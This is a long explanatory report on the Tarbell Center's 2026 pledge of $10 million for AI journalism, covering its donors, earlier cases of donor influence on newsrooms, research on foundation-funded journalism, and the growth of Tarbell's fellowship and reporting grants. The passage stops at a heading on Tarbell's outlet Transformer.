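# The Tarbell Center's $10 million pledge for journalism about artificial intelligence

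## The pledge and what is needed to understand it

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that trains and pays journalists to cover artificial intelligence, pledged to give at least $10 million to newsrooms and other media projects by the end of 2027. The news site Semafor broke the story on October 4. Its media editor, Tani (2026), described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement" in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. Tarbell announced the pledge the next day. Reporting on the announcement in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, Roush (2026) wrote that the money can pay for new reporting teams, investigative units and specialist sections at existing outlets, and for new media ventures and series. The first two grants went to projects connected with NPR, the American public radio network.

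The AI safety movement takes a side in the debate over how governments should treat AI, and Tarbell's grantees will cover that debate, among other subjects. Most disputes about the pledge stem from this overlap.

### The parties

Tarbell began in 2022 as the Tarbell Fellowship. Its founder and executive director, Cillian Crosson, came from the charity world, where he had co-founded two other organisations and taken part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. The fellowship is still the best-known part of Tarbell's work. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, it gives journalists three months of training, then nine months as reporters in a host newsroom on a salary paid by Tarbell. Tarbell also gives smaller grants for particular pieces of reporting, funds residencies for senior writers, and publishes *Transformer*, a news outlet about AI.

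In a 2025 fundraising appeal, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Tarbell told donors that advanced AI could arrive within 5 to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism, mass unemployment or AI systems that humans no longer control. It wanted the press to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that understands these risks in depth. Its profile on the charity jobs site Idealist, also titled *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, is more neutral. There Tarbell says that AI may shape history "for better or worse", and promises to choose whom it funds on merit and understanding, regardless of ideology. The two texts are compatible, but the profile doesn't show how seriously Tarbell takes the worse outcome.

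Most of the Tarbell Center's money comes from Coefficient Giving. Manifund, a platform through which donors fund AI safety projects, keeps a public database of grants in the field. Its entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million received from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of this, about $23.1 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety, supplied another 8%.

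Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker and adviser to wealthy donors. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, and older articles about Tarbell use that name. It works mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. AI is one of its many causes, and its companion post on the name change also lists malaria vaccines, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing. In July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends health charities in poor countries, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. Tarbell gets nearly all of its income from Coefficient Giving but receives only a small share of the money Coefficient Giving directs.

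Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015. It reasons that a company that makes its AI more capable is rewarded quickly, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall largely on other people. Competition therefore leads companies to spend too little on safety, and Coefficient Giving thinks philanthropy should fill the gap. It also sees enormous promise in AI, but *Project Tailwind*, its 2026 call for people to start new safety organisations, opens with the line "The world is not ready for transformative AI".

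The *AI safety movement* is made up of researchers, donors and campaigners who believe that advanced AI could cause very great harm, even human extinction, and who work to prevent it. Some do technical research on how to keep AI systems under control, and others press for laws. Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

*Effective altruism* is a different movement with many of the same people and donors. Its followers try to do the most good per dollar or per hour. Outsiders often find their causes an odd assortment. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) lists bed nets, cheap eye surgery, AI safety and the welfare of shrimp. Some followers "earn to give", meaning they seek a high income in order to donate it. The best known of these was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency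 exchange FTX. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) recounts how his conviction for fraud nearly discredited the movement. The affair still matters to organisations with money from this circle. In September 2026, ten days before the pledge became public, Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former associate of Bankman-Fried who had pleaded guilty to fraud.

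More money is probably on its way. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, a projection from his own organisation's model. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies. A donor to AI journalism could then be someone who fears the technology and has grown rich from it.

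*Accelerationists* want AI developed fast and with little regulation. They argue that delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a cure, and that heavy rules mostly protect the large companies that can afford to comply. To them, a journalism fund with donors who fear catastrophe looks like a way of paying to alarm the public. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, made a similar charge against the fellowship. Crosson replied that Tarbell is strictly independent of its donors and that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell. There is also some direct friction, since Tarbell's 2025 appeal named Leading the Future, a pro-AI super-PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), as an example of the lobbying that journalists should investigate.

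### How money reaches a newsroom

A newsroom can live on subscriptions, advertising, an owner's wealth or donations, and many combine several of these. Each source of money can influence coverage. Subscribers pay for what interests them and may cancel over what annoys them. Advertisers pay for attention, which favours stories that many people click on, and a large advertiser can withdraw its business after a hostile article. An owner who covers the losses usually has other companies, which reporters may hesitate to criticise. Donations can free a newsroom from some of these pressures, but they also make it dependent on its donors.

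Assessing how Tarbell's money affects the news requires a comparison with the coverage that other sources of income would have produced, and that coverage is not a neutral baseline. In its 2025 appeal, Tarbell argued that newsrooms short of money drop expensive investigations first, and that even a technology desk that follows AI closely tends to put model releases and funding deals ahead of slower developments.

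Donations also come in two forms. A newsroom can spend a general gift as it sees fit. Press Forward, a coalition of American foundations, gave $20 million in general gifts to 205 local newsrooms over two years. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, found that the grants helped small outlets fill gaps and try new things, but that two payments of $50,000 did not go far toward hiring.

Some gifts to journalism are meant for coverage of a particular subject. In 2026 a group of donors called Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalists, to equip reporters around the world to cover AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. All of Tarbell's new fund must likewise go to coverage of AI.

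In practice the two can be hard to separate. Money for one subject frees other money in the budget, and a newsroom may care about a donor's goodwill when it covers subjects outside the grant. The *Washington Examiner* cites the example of *The Argument*, a centre-left opinion outlet that Open Philanthropy gave $1 million in 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The outlet later published, among other things, a piece in favour of the right to sue AI companies and a favourable review of a book that accuses those companies of risking human extinction. The *Examiner* presents this as a sign of influence. It could be, but opinion writers might well have produced the same articles without the grant, and a handful of headlines is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

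### Independence, firewall and disclosure

An invented example illustrates the vocabulary. A retired engineer suspects that old lead pipes are contaminating her city's water, and she chairs a small group that campaigns to replace them. She offers the local newspaper $80,000 a year for two years to employ a water reporter, and the newspaper accepts.

*Editorial independence* means that the newspaper's editors decide what to report, how to report it and whether to publish, and that donors have no say. If the reporter finds that the water is clean, or that the engineer's group has exaggerated its test results, the newspaper prints the story.

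A *firewall* is the rule that keeps donors out of these decisions. Under the engineer's agreement with the newspaper, she may not propose stories, see drafts or discuss coverage with the reporter. Real newsrooms write such rules down, as two nonprofit outlets do in The Examination's *Policies* and Proof News' *Donors*. Both pages follow the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of such outlets. Each outlet keeps full authority over its content and a firewall between its revenue sources and its coverage decisions. Both pages add that taking a donor's money does not mean endorsing the donor.

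*Disclosure* means telling readers who paid for a piece of journalism and how that payer is connected with its subject. Naming the engineer under the article is not enough, because readers also need to know that she leads the campaign for new pipes. How far disclosure should reach is a matter of judgement. Under *Transformer*'s *Editorial standards and ethics*, the outlet discloses the relationship whenever it reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. The rule doesn't cover an article on AI regulation that mentions no funder, even though *Transformer*'s main funder, Coefficient Giving, cares a great deal about AI regulation. Readers can learn of the connection by checking the policy page.

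### Where a donor can still affect coverage

Even if the newspaper follows all these rules exactly, the engineer can affect its coverage at three points without speaking to the reporter.

**Choosing the subject.** The city now has a water reporter but still has no one covering the buses or the schools. Every article about water may be accurate and fair, but the newspaper as a whole will still give readers the impression that water is the city's biggest problem. Disclosing the gift does little to help, because a disclosure note can't appear on a story that was never written. The size of the effect depends on what the newspaper would have done without the gift. If it already had a water reporter and now moves that person to the schools, the gift has in effect paid for schools coverage.

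**Choosing the recipient.** If three newspapers want the money, the engineer can pick the one whose editor already thinks the pipes are a scandal and will need no instructions. Something like this is visible at *Transformer*, whose editors say openly that they cover AI believing that it may soon transform society and could pose risks on the same scale. Even if their firewall is perfect, readers still get coverage from a standpoint close to the main funder's.

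Tarbell's promise to select on "understanding" poses a difficulty. In its 2025 appeal, it said journalists were sceptical about transformative AI and its risks largely because few of them had engaged deeply with the evidence. A selector who believes this may, in good faith, mistake a well-informed sceptic for an uninformed one. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who directed $10,000 to Tarbell, offered some contrary evidence in a comment on the appeal on Manifund. He wrote that Tarbell's journalists had read his papers, made fewer factual errors than most and often asked critical questions, and added that he did not mean they shared his opinions. His account carries less weight than an outsider's would because he is a supporter, but he was describing how reporters had questioned his own work.

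The gift runs out after two years, and the reporter's job then depends on whether the engineer gives again. The engineer has asked for nothing, but the reporter knows that she reads the newspaper. Spending the spring on a long investigation that might find nothing wrong with the pipes begins to seem like a poor use of time. Editors may feel the pressure more than reporters do, because they will have to find the money for the salary. Even if a firewall stops messages from the donor, people can still guess what she would like.

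This pressure can affect both Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. A newsroom that has built a team on a Tarbell grant will want another, and Tarbell must seek more funding from Coefficient Giving, which has provided 89% of its money so far. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Both restrict what a funder may do during a grant, but the funder still decides afterwards whether to renew it.

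Hardly anyone denies that a donor who pays for a water reporter gets more articles about water, and few would call that corrupt in itself. The dispute is over whether a donor with a view on a subject can pay for reporting on it without influencing more than the choice of subject, such as which facts the reporter looks for, whom she believes, and what she leaves alone.

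## Before Tarbell: donors in the newsroom and what studies found

From the 1960s to the 1990s, American news companies earned enough from advertising to pay for investigations and foreign reporting. The internet took away much of that income, and the companies cut reporting jobs. In the mid-2000s, foundations began to fund some of the lost work, according to *Foundations* (2017), a New York University press release about research by Rodney Benson, a media scholar there.

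Public broadcasters had taken foundation money for decades before hundreds of newsrooms came to depend on it. The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) had 95 members in 2013, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *For Nonprofit Newsrooms, Ethical Funding Is Essential*, and now has 500, according to INN's *Membership Standards*. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a review of the research, cites a survey that found foundations and other institutions supply about half of the members' revenue. Some for-profit newspapers, such as The Seattle Times, also seek grants.

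Lincoln also cites an industry estimate that foundations have put more than $11 billion into media and journalism projects worldwide since 2009. Much of that money does not reach reporters. In *Funding the News* (2018), Nisbet, Wihbey and colleagues examined $1.8 billion in grants made between 2010 and 2015. Public media received 44% of it, and about a third went to things like journalism schools, fellowships, research and a museum of news. Digital nonprofit newsrooms received about $331 million directly, and 25 organisations received 80% of the money for nonprofit newsrooms. Benson estimated that foundations gave news organisations about $150 million a year, less than a tenth of the fall in annual commercial spending on news since 2008.

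Donors have therefore replaced only a small part of what advertising used to pay for. But newsrooms have so little other money that whether they cover a subject can depend on a single grant.

### "Pension Peril"

In September 2013 WNET, New York's public television station, began "Pension Peril", a series on the cost of public employees' pensions, according to a New York Times report quoted in *WNET, Exposed, to Return Tainted Money for Pension Series* (Mitchell, 2014). The series ran on the weekend edition of PBS NewsHour, which WNET produced and PBS, the national public television service, distributed. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation paid for the series with a $3.5 million grant. John Arnold, a billionaire and former Enron energy trader, was also funding a political campaign to cut public employees' pensions.

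The journalist David Sirota exposed the arrangement on the website PandoDaily on February 12, 2014. In *PBS*, a shorter article for the magazine In These Times, he acknowledged that viewers could see the foundation's name in a long list of the programme's sponsors. But nobody told them that the foundation was paying for this series in particular, or that its founder was campaigning on the same subject. One segment covered a Californian ballot initiative to reduce pensions without mentioning that Arnold was helping to fund the initiative.

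The Laura and John Arnold Foundation replied that WNET had chosen the subject itself and approached several funders, and that the grant agreement had no provisions on editorial content. WNET agreed that the foundation had never tried to direct its reporting. But the series' stated purpose in the agreement was to educate millions of Americans about "looming debt" and the "tough choices ahead", with a special focus on leaders who were tackling the problem and on models of reform. An editor with full independence under that contract could still start from the donor's view of the problem.

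PBS had an ombudsman, Michael Getler, whose job was to criticise it from within. In *Tensions Over Pensions*, he wrote that the segments he saw did not strike him as biased, though he was no expert on pensions. He still objected to the grant because he thought it failed PBS's "perception test". Under that test, a programme must refuse money if the funder's interests are so closely tied to the programme's subject that a significant part of the public would conclude that the funder had influenced it, even if the funder had not. Getler also thought WNET had disclosed the grant so poorly that viewers had no chance of noticing it.

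Two days after Sirota's article appeared, WNET and PBS (2014) announced that WNET would return the money. PBS stood by the reporting, while a WNET vice-president said the station had misapplied the funding guidelines. The series went on hiatus.

Some critics thought the coverage itself was slanted, mostly by omission. *How PBS sold its soul to a billionaire donor*, a 2014 Los Angeles Times column, said the California segment blamed pensions for the city of Vallejo's bankruptcy and barely mentioned the loss of its shipyard. The column also said the segment left out a decision in the 1990s, when the stock market was soaring, to let cities skip their yearly pension contributions. In a reply that Nonprofit Quarterly quoted, Sirota said the slant lay in the series' premise that pensions were driving state and local budget crises, but he did not accuse the reporters of knowingly following Arnold's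 line.

The Los Angeles Times columnist also called the series typical of reporting on public pensions, which weakens the case against the grant. If newsrooms without Arnold's money covered pensions the same way, the grant may have paid for more coverage without changing its slant. Testing this would require comparing WNET's segments with pension stories from stations without such a grant.

The foundation, which later became Arnold Ventures, continued to fund journalism after the affair. It has given more than $60 million to journalism since 2013 and funds eighty outlets, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It gave $4 million over three years to help start Houston Landing, a local newsroom. When the Landing later asked about further funding, Arnold Ventures said there would be none.

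### How often donors interfere

Researchers have mostly studied donors' influence by asking the people involved. Scott, Bunce and Wright studied nonprofit international news, where few outlets would survive without foundations, in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019). Of their 74 interviews in 2017, ten were with foundations and nine with intermediaries, which pass foundation money on to journalists, as Tarbell does now. The other 55 were with 47 people at 13 news outlets.

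The foundations generally did not try to influence the content of the journalism they funded. Some of their staff had been journalists and cared about independence for its own sake. Foundations also had a self-interested reason not to interfere, because one that hopes to change policy on human trafficking, for example, wants the subject covered by an outlet that readers trust, and interfering would damage that trust.

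However, Scott and colleagues cite earlier research by Anya Schiffrin on donor-funded media in poorer countries, where journalists told her that donors had called to suggest a story or criticise one already published. A 2023 survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, and two partners gives a rough idea of how common this is in newsrooms that take grants. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that six of 138 for-profit outlets said they had changed content because of a donor, four of them "hardly ever". Four outlets said that funders usually or always saw work before publication. The true numbers could be higher, because newsrooms have good reason not to admit to either practice. In the same survey, 72% of the for-profit outlets had no policy on disclosing their funders, whereas 68% of the nonprofit newsrooms had a written one.

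### Influence without interference

Scott and colleagues found that the precautions foundations took to protect independence had side effects. Many foundations avoided announcing what they wanted to fund because they feared newsrooms would change their plans to match. Editors had to guess, and spent months at conferences and on the phone looking for what both sides called "areas of alignment". An officer at the Gates Foundation recalled one such search that took almost three years.

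The resulting agreement usually funded a theme, such as global health. A broad theme lets editors choose the stories and say they would have covered the subject anyway, and it lets the foundation tell its board that the money serves its goals. The outlets' overall coverage then drifted towards what the most active foundations cared about. Trafficking, land rights, global health and development were among the best-funded subjects, while human rights, humanitarian aid and press freedom received less. Outlets also became more likely to report events in ways that fitted their funded themes, for instance as health stories.

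Most of these foundations also wanted evidence of "impact", such as a change in policy or public opinion. Journalists seldom objected in principle and complained mainly that impact was hard to measure. But they described interference in particular stories as intolerable. Scott and colleagues suspect that the demand for impact gradually moves reporters towards journalism that aims at an outcome. They spoke to people at only one point in time, so they could not observe this change.

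Grants also take up working time, because someone has to court donors, prepare budgets and write reports. That favours large outlets with staff to spare. Two small outlets, the International Reporting Project and Humanosphere, closed during the research or soon after, and a senior person at each partly blamed the outlet's unwillingness or inability to sell itself to donors. Even if no donor objects to a story, the outlets that survive are likely to be those most willing to adapt to donors.

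Benson had warned of a similar drift in *Can Foundations Solve the Journalism Crisis?* (2017). He compared the boards of commercial news companies, foundations and nonprofit newsrooms by their members' professions and education, and interviewed foundation officials and journalists. He argued that newsrooms that depend on project grants risk being captured by foundations' agendas and are less able to investigate what they themselves think most important. He wanted foundations to give long-term funding without conditions.

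Benson's comparison of boards is less damning than that argument. People from business and finance dominated all three kinds of organisation, though slightly less so at the foundations and nonprofits. The comparison also doesn't show what editors publish under those boards. Benson found that nonprofit newsrooms tended to do more public affairs and investigative reporting than most commercial media. His larger complaint, as he told Owen (2017) in *Are nonprofit news sites just creating more content for elites*, was that many end up serving affluent, educated readers who already get plenty of good news. Foundations ask newsrooms to reach many people, which means giving stories away, but also to become self-supporting by finding readers who will pay.

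Ferrucci and Nelson (2019), in *The New Advertisers*, asked how donors affect journalists' sense of control over their work. Ferrucci interviewed 37 journalists at 30 American nonprofit newsrooms between 2015 and 2018, then seven employees of five foundations. All but one of the journalists mentioned grants that required them to use a new technology, such as virtual reality, and most said that foundations were pushing them to consult their audiences more. Some also had to promote the foundation's work at conferences or in trade magazines. The journalists often doubted that any of this improved their reporting, and resented the time it took. One foundation employee admitted having no idea whether an audience tool the foundation paid for worked.

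Ferrucci and Nelson compare foundations with advertisers. Newsrooms built a firewall against advertisers because everyone agreed that advertisers should have no say in the news. Many foundations, by contrast, give money to change how journalists work, so their grants require the outside influence that a firewall is meant to prevent. The comparison has limits, because a foundation that requires a newsroom to use virtual reality intrudes on its work but doesn't favour either side of a political dispute.

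Differences between the donors help explain why the two interview studies found different effects. The foundations in Ferrucci and Nelson's study, such as the Knight Foundation, mainly had views about journalism, and journalists felt pressure over their methods. Most of the donors that Scott and colleagues studied had views about health or slavery, and they had the most influence on which subjects journalists covered. Donors to AI journalism who worry about AI are more like the second group.

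### What the interviews can and can't show

Interviews are a good way to learn how a grant comes about. Humanosphere's readers could not have told from its articles how much time its editor spent looking for money. Interviews also show what journalists think is happening to them, which matters because reporters can act on a guess about what a donor wants.

These studies are weaker as a measure of independence. Both journalists and foundations benefit from saying that donors leave the news alone, and Scott and colleagues distinguish between having autonomy and displaying it. Ferrucci and Nelson say they studied only perceptions and that their results do not represent journalism as a whole. Neither study compared its newsrooms with similar ones that had no grants. A reporter may also have absorbed a donor's outlook without noticing, or shared it from the start, and would then truthfully report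 no pressure.

This may partly explain why the findings conflict. In some of the research Lincoln reviews, journalists felt pushed to avoid certain topics or adopt a funder's politics, while in other research they successfully pushed back. In one recent set of interviews with American funders, most said they honoured editorial independence but defined it differently. Readers seem less worried than scholars. An American survey cited by Lincoln found that people trusted foundation-funded news considerably more than news paid for by advertising.

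Few studies have examined the coverage itself, which would provide the most direct evidence of donor influence. Scott and colleagues noted in 2019 that no comprehensive analysis of content supported the claims about subtle influence. Six years later, Lincoln still found a "dearth" of work on how philanthropy affects what newsrooms publish. She proposed comparing how foundation-funded and commercial outlets cover the same subject, and following newsrooms over several years to see whether their coverage changes.

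The second design would be more convincing for a fund like Tarbell's. A donor can choose newsrooms that already agree with it, so funded and unfunded outlets might have differed before any money arrived. If researchers followed both groups from before the grants, they could see whether the funded newsrooms changed more than the others. They would need to measure the number of stories on the subject separately from the choice of sources, the facts left out and the remedies discussed, because a grant could double the number of stories without changing the rest.

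### The Institute for Nonprofit News standard

In the meantime, newsrooms rely on rules. INN provides a model policy, which members post on their own sites, as in Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* and Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy*. Its first three clauses, on editorial authority, the firewall and endorsement, are the ones that The Examination and Proof News also follow. The others amount to the following:

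- The newsroom accepts gifts, grants and sponsorships for its general support, but makes its news judgements independently of them.
- It may consider a donation for coverage of a particular topic, as long as it keeps editorial control of that coverage.
- It gives nobody a right to review or influence its content, or to distribute it without authorisation.
- It publicly names every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year.
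- It takes anonymous donations only for general support, and only with safeguards that let it spend the money independently.

The clause on particular topics matters most for a fund devoted to a single subject. Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn scientific papers, leaves that clause out of its version.

INN also says members should write their independence policy into grant agreements, refrain from advocating specific policies, and generally keep anonymous money to 15% of revenue or less, and it considers these points when it assesses a newsroom. INN is sceptical about firewalls, although its own model policy includes one. It points out that the public cannot tell whether a firewall works, and argues that openness about funding does more to prevent conflicts of interest because readers can then judge for themselves.

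That approach is more permissive than PBS's. INN has no perception test, so a newsroom following its rules could probably have kept the Arnold grant if it had controlled the series and named the donor. Listing the donor on its website would have met the naming requirement, although few people who watch a report on pensions will look for such a list.

### Sam Bankman-Fried's money

In 2022 several newsrooms had to decide what to do about a donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who turned out to be a criminal. His family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, had promised ProPublica, an investigative nonprofit, $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics and biological threats, and had paid about $1.6 million of it. It had promised the Intercept, another nonprofit outlet, $4 million for similar coverage and paid $500,000. It also gave $200,000 to Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by effective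 altruism, for a reporting project planned for 2023. Bankman-Fried separately bought a stake in Semafor for about $10 million.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. ProPublica and Vox said they would return the money they had received, and Vox put its project on hold. The Intercept lost the rest of its grant, which left it with a large budget shortfall. Semafor announced in January 2023 that it would buy back Bankman-Fried's stake and keep the money in a separate account until the authorities said where it should go. It later raised $19 million from other investors.

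Nobody has shown that any of this money changed what the outlets wrote about Bankman-Fried or his industry. The Intercept disclosed its grant when it reported on his political activities. Days after the bankruptcy, when he had no money left to give, Vox published messages in which he cursed regulators and suggested that much of his talk about ethics had been for show.

Coverage from the months before the collapse would be a better test, but it is harder to interpret because much of the press admired him at the time. Fortune, which was not among his grantees, asked on a 2022 cover whether he was the next Warren Buffett. If the outlets he funded were slow to question him, so were many others. His grants did visibly affect which subjects were covered. They were meant to pay for more reporting on pandemics, a long-standing concern of effective altruists, and some of that work stopped when the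 funding ended.

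## 2022 to 2025: how Tarbell grew from a fellowship into a funder

In September 2022, a careers charity called Training for Good invited journalists with up to five years' experience to apply for a one-year fellowship. The programme was named after Ida Tarbell, whose reporting in the early 1900s helped lead to the break-up of Standard Oil. Training for Good, which Crosson had founded the year before, also ran a fellowship in European technology policy.

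AI was not yet the fellowship's main subject in 2022. *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open* (Crosson and Training for Good, 2022) gave global poverty and existential risks as examples of what fellows might cover. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and many effective altruists count advanced AI among them. Training for Good expected graduates to take an "impact-focused perspective" into major newsrooms.

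More than 950 people applied for the fellowship's first year, 2023. Tarbell chose seven, five of them full-time. Three of the five went to TIME, one went to Coda, an online magazine, and one freelanced for the New Yorker. When Tarbell sought funding for 2024, it described what four of the fellows were doing next. One would cover global development at TIME, another would cover nuclear policy and national security at Semafor, and a third was writing about intimate partner violence for the New Yorker. Only the fourth planned to cover the risks of AI, with a philanthropic grant.

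From 2024 Tarbell accepted only fellows who would cover AI. Crosson (2023) explained why to the forum's readers in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*. He wrote that people who wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI were neglecting journalism as a career. Journalists, he argued, could direct public debate towards the most important risks, get policy proposals and safety standards discussed, and hold the leading AI companies to account. He also asked for applicants who wanted the truth of a story "even when it conflicts with prior beliefs". An honest reporter can both seek the truth and help reduce AI risk, but Crosson was recruiting for journalism as a way to reduce that risk, which is a narrower purpose than better reporting on AI.

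For a while Tarbell continued to use Training for Good's name in its finances. According to an early Tarbell fundraising page, its fiscal sponsor was the Players Philanthropy Fund, an established charity that legally received donations on Tarbell's behalf. By September 2025 Tarbell was raising money as the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and had four programmes. In 2024 it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories about AI by 2029, and in 2025 it set a target of 10,000 by 2030.

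### The fellowship, step by step

Tarbell planned for five fellows in 2024, and by July of that year it had placed people at six outlets. It had 16 fellows in 2025 and planned for 20 in 2026, five of them senior journalists.

In a 2024 job advertisement, Tarbell said its staff had narrowed a pool of more than 1,000 candidates by reading written applications, grading writing samples without knowing who had written them, and interviewing the most promising people. By October 2025 the pool had passed 2,000, according to Sawyer Bernath, who runs Tarbell's operations, in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025). In the current round, candidates also take a work test, and those who pass Tarbell's interview go on to interviews with newsrooms. Newsrooms therefore have a say in whom they get, but they choose from Tarbell's shortlist.

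In its call for the 2025 fellowship, Tarbell wrote that its ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". A well-qualified reporter who thought those risks overblown would not have fitted that description. For 2026, Tarbell asked instead for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", which could include a sceptic. It also dropped its earlier remark that people worried about AI risk were neglecting journalism. Tarbell posted both calls on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers mostly shared its concerns, so neither is a reliable guide to whom it picked. Comparing what the fellows wrote before they joined would provide better evidence.

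The fellows then take a remote course called AI Journalism Fundamentals. Crosson planned eight weeks at about ten hours a week for 2024, and the course had grown to ten weeks by the 2025 round. It covers reporting skills, how AI systems work, and how governments and companies try to control them. Fellows attend guest lectures and hand in graded assignments. Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship*, a job listing for the 2026 round, also mentions mentoring. Fellows spend another week together at a summit, which Tarbell moved from Oxford to the San Francisco Bay Area.

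Tarbell can influence a reporter more during the course than at any later stage. Whoever writes a curriculum decides which facts and experts count as basic knowledge, and a newsroom's firewall does not cover what its reporters learned before they arrived. Journalism schools and companies that brief reporters on their own products have this kind of influence too. But most fellows are early in their careers, and the course may be their first thorough training in AI.

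According to Crosson, the host newsroom alone directs and edits the fellow's work during the nine-month placement. Tarbell once planned a closer role for itself in a pilot called Tarbell Voices. Its staff would have worked with 10 to 20 people, possibly including full-time experts in AI governance, on one article each a month. Tarbell, which raised the money, would also have edited the articles and helped place them in major outlets. Tarbell did not include Voices when it listed its programmes in July 2024.

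Fellows' pay has risen sharply. Fellows in the 2024 round could expect $35,000 to $50,000. For 2026, Tarbell offered $60,000 to $80,000, and up to $110,000 for senior fellows. Salaries in the 2027 round, which is now open, are $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for the most experienced fellows, according to the Tarbell Center. Salaries at that level can attract reporters who already have good jobs.

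Tarbell has also offered to extend placements beyond nine months and pay for the extra time if both sides want it, up to 24 months in the 2025 round. Renewal therefore puts pressure on individual reporters as well as newsrooms, because a fellow who hopes for a second year needs Tarbell's approval while still writing about AI. Nobody has shown that Tarbell used an extension to reward or punish coverage.

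The 2025 hosts included the Los Angeles Times, TIME, MIT Technology Review, the South China Morning Post, The Verge, the conservative outlet The Dispatch, and small newsletters such as ChinaTalk and Understanding AI. Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News have also hosted fellows, and the NBC News fellow was at the centre of a dispute in late 2025. A free full-time reporter can change what a newsletter with a handful of staff is able to publish. Bloomberg could afford to hire its own reporter, so the fellowship may only have saved the company a salary.

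By September 2025, 42% of full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, according to Tarbell's appeal on Manifund. Others freelanced, stayed at their hosts on extensions Tarbell paid for, or left journalism. The 42% figure is well above Crosson's early expectations. For the 2024 cohort, he had estimated a 60% chance that at least one fellow in five would be at a major newsroom five years later and devoting at least a fifth of their writing to AI. Five years have not passed, so that forecast cannot yet be judged.

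### Reporting grants

In 2024, Tarbell added reporting grants, which pay for individual stories, to its fellowship, which pays for a person. The grants were $1,000 to $15,000 each, and Tarbell planned to give out about $350,000 in 2025. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* that Tarbell raised the upper limit to $20,000 in January 2026. Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply.

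A journalist proposes a story and a budget, which can include working time, travel, data and other costs. Applicants do not need an outlet lined up, but successful ones may have to get a letter of interest from an editor before Tarbell pays, according to Creative Writing News. That gives an outside editor a chance to reject the idea. It does less to protect stories that Tarbell declines, because an expensive investigation without a grant may never reach an editor.

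The subjects Tarbell wants covered have broadened. It first asked for reporting on present and future harms from frontier models, the inner workings of leading AI companies, and lobbying over AI policy. For the round that closed in May 2025, it wanted forward-looking stories on subjects including AI policymaking, government and military uses of AI, and the capabilities and safeguards of AI systems, according to i79 Media's *Tarbell grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for artificial intelligence reporting*. By June 2026 it had six areas, which *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists as accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, policy and politics, explainers and analysis, governments and armies, effects on work, and developments in China.

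Jobs and explainers have little to do with catastrophe, and someone optimistic about AI could write a good proposal on either. But accountability reporting on AI companies is still first on the June list. An investigation into exaggerated claims by AI safety groups would fit less obviously, although "policy and politics" could cover it. The published lists do not show how Tarbell would judge such a proposal.

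The grants had paid for more than 25 projects by September 2025, and Tarbell highlighted three of them to donors. One, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico, looked at the American weapons company Anduril and its ambitions in Britain. Another was "Power Hungry", MIT Technology Review's project on AI and energy. The third was an article in Le Monde, published around the time of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, on how to evaluate the safety of AI models. Only the last covers a subject that is mainly a concern of the AI safety movement. Tarbell would have had good reason to show donors different examples if it were using the grants to spread warnings about extinction.

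Tarbell did not tell donors what any of the three had changed. The most concrete result it has claimed involves a 2022 article on nursing homes by one of its first fellows. Tarbell thought the article was likely to lead to a major change in the law, but the fellow wrote it before the fellowship began, so the fellowship was not responsible for it.

In 2024, Tarbell also started residencies, which give senior writers money and time to study AI or work on a longer project. One of the first residents, Nathaniel Popper, who had covered technology for the New York Times, spent six months on research before joining Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at the news site Rest of World, covered AI in China as the 2025 resident.

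### *Transformer*

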